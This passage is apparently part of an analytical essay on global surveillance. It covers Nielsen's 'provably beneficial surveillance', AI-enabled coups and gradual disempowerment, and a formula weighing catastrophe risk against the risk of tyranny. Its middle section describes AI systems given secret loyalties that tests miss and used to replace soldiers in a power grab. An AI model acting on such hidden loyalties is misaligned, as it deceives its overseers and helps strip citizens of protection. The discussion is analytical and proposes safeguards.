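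Splitting authority still requires trust in whoever appoints the key holders, and in the engineers who write and can update the software. A ruler who controls the army may not need the key, since he can order the engineers to build a new system that uses the same cameras.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would protect existing liberties, many kinds of privacy and most scientific research, while detecting and suppressing catastrophic dangers. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proof where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

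Nielsen is encouraged by how little harm some existing systems seem to have done. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet serious abuses of that knowledge seem rare. He doesn't propose the technology companies or the American security agencies as models, but he wants to know why they have been less harmful than he would have expected. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among groups with different motives, and have faced no effective competition, so he thinks designers have barely explored the alternatives. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what an organization can do when it puts its users first.

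Nielsen's examples are less reassuring than he suggests. Apple cannot arrest anyone, and its customers can buy another phone. Signal protects its users largely by collecting almost nothing about them, which a system for finding plotters could not do. Nielsen also says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, so it is hard to see where effective competition would come from. Several agencies could check one another's work, but people who disliked their national surveillance system could not switch to another.

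A proof could show that the system reveals only evidence of the dangers on its list. People would still have to trust whoever wrote the list. A government could call its opponents a catastrophic danger and add them to the list, and the proof would still hold. Nielsen has not proposed a design, and he suspects there are other ways out of a vulnerable world.

### When rulers no longer need people

Most safeguards against tyranny depend on people refusing to take part. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some commanders held back from carrying out his orders, crowds got in the soldiers' way, and enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote the decree down within hours.

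Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. Anyone seizing power has until now needed soldiers and officials, but AI systems might eventually do their work. The paper describes three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them secret loyalties that tests do not reveal. And a few people could gain sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The paper recommends rules against systems loyal to one person, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most capable models among the bodies meant to check one another.

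*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route that needs no coup. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and labour. If AI did most of the work, a government could ignore its people much more easily. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic likewise worries that with AI, autocrats would no longer need people to carry out their orders. He includes AI companies among the groups that might seize power.

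These are scenarios, and nobody has yet taken over a country in this way. But they make cheap surveillance look more dangerous, because the automation that lowers the cost of a worldwide system to around $140 per person also removes most of the people who could stop its misuse. Suppose one in a thousand employees would expose a serious abuse. A system with 17 million staff would have about 17,000 potential whistleblowers. If AI did nearly all the work and 100 people ran the system, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance of having even one.

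In a note, Bostrom considers the even worse possibility that a ruler with a centralized AI police force and robot workers could kill much of his own population without fearing a revolt or an economic collapse. He adds that such a ruler would usually have less reason to do so, because the ruler would already be secure and rich. This makes mass killing seem less likely, but it doesn't suggest that the regime would end any sooner.

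The same technology can also make individuals more dangerous, so restricting it means trading one risk against the other. Limiting a powerful model to a few people makes it harder for a lone attacker to misuse, but it gives those few the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Sharing it among courts, parliaments and independent auditors would reduce the danger of exclusive access, with far less risk of misuse than releasing it to everyone.

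### Weighing the two risks

How much control is worth having depends on two probabilities: that individuals will cause a catastrophe, and that the state will. Let *v* be the chance that individuals would cause one this century without a proposed system, and *r* the share of that risk that the system removes. Let *t* be the chance of lasting tyranny that the system adds, and *w* how bad such a tyranny is compared with the other catastrophe. The system does more good than harm if:

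*v × r > w × t*

If worldwide surveillance made Caplan's totalitarian government ten times as likely, it would add about 4.5 percentage points to the risk over a century. The table shows how large *v* would have to be for systems that add 1 or 5 points.

| Share of the risk removed | Added chance of tyranny | Needed *v*, if both are equally bad | Needed *v*, if tyranny is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
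| 95% | 1 point | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 5 points | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 5 points | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 5 points | 50% | 100% |

The system's reliability matters a great deal, because stopping almost everyone can be little better than not trying. In the earlier example, the government did not know how many people were capable of an attack. If tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe the government was trying to prevent, stopping 99 per cent of attempts would justify adding less than 4 percentage points to the risk of tyranny, while stopping 99.987 per cent would justify adding up to about 49. A surveillance system that works slightly less well than its designers promise could therefore bring nearly all of the danger of tyranny and hardly any of the benefit.

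The badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe, *w*, depends on the kind of tyranny and the kind of catastrophe people fear. A civilization that lost 15 per cent of its people might recover within a century or two, while a world regime without rivals might last for thousands of years, so *w* could be well above one. If individuals could cause extinction, *w* would probably be below one, because even a very long tyranny might eventually end.

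Vaccines, respirators and clean air reduce *v*, which weakens the case for surveillance. AI could increase *v* by helping attackers, and *t* by replacing the officials who might refuse a tyrant's orders. Keeping surveillance national would lower *t*, since rival states and places of refuge would remain, but it would also lower *r*, because an attacker could work from a country without surveillance.

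Narrow measures are much easier to justify. Suppose that DNA screening removed only 20 per cent of the risk from individuals and added a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, screening would be worth having as long as the chance of individuals causing a catastrophe this century was above one in 2,000.
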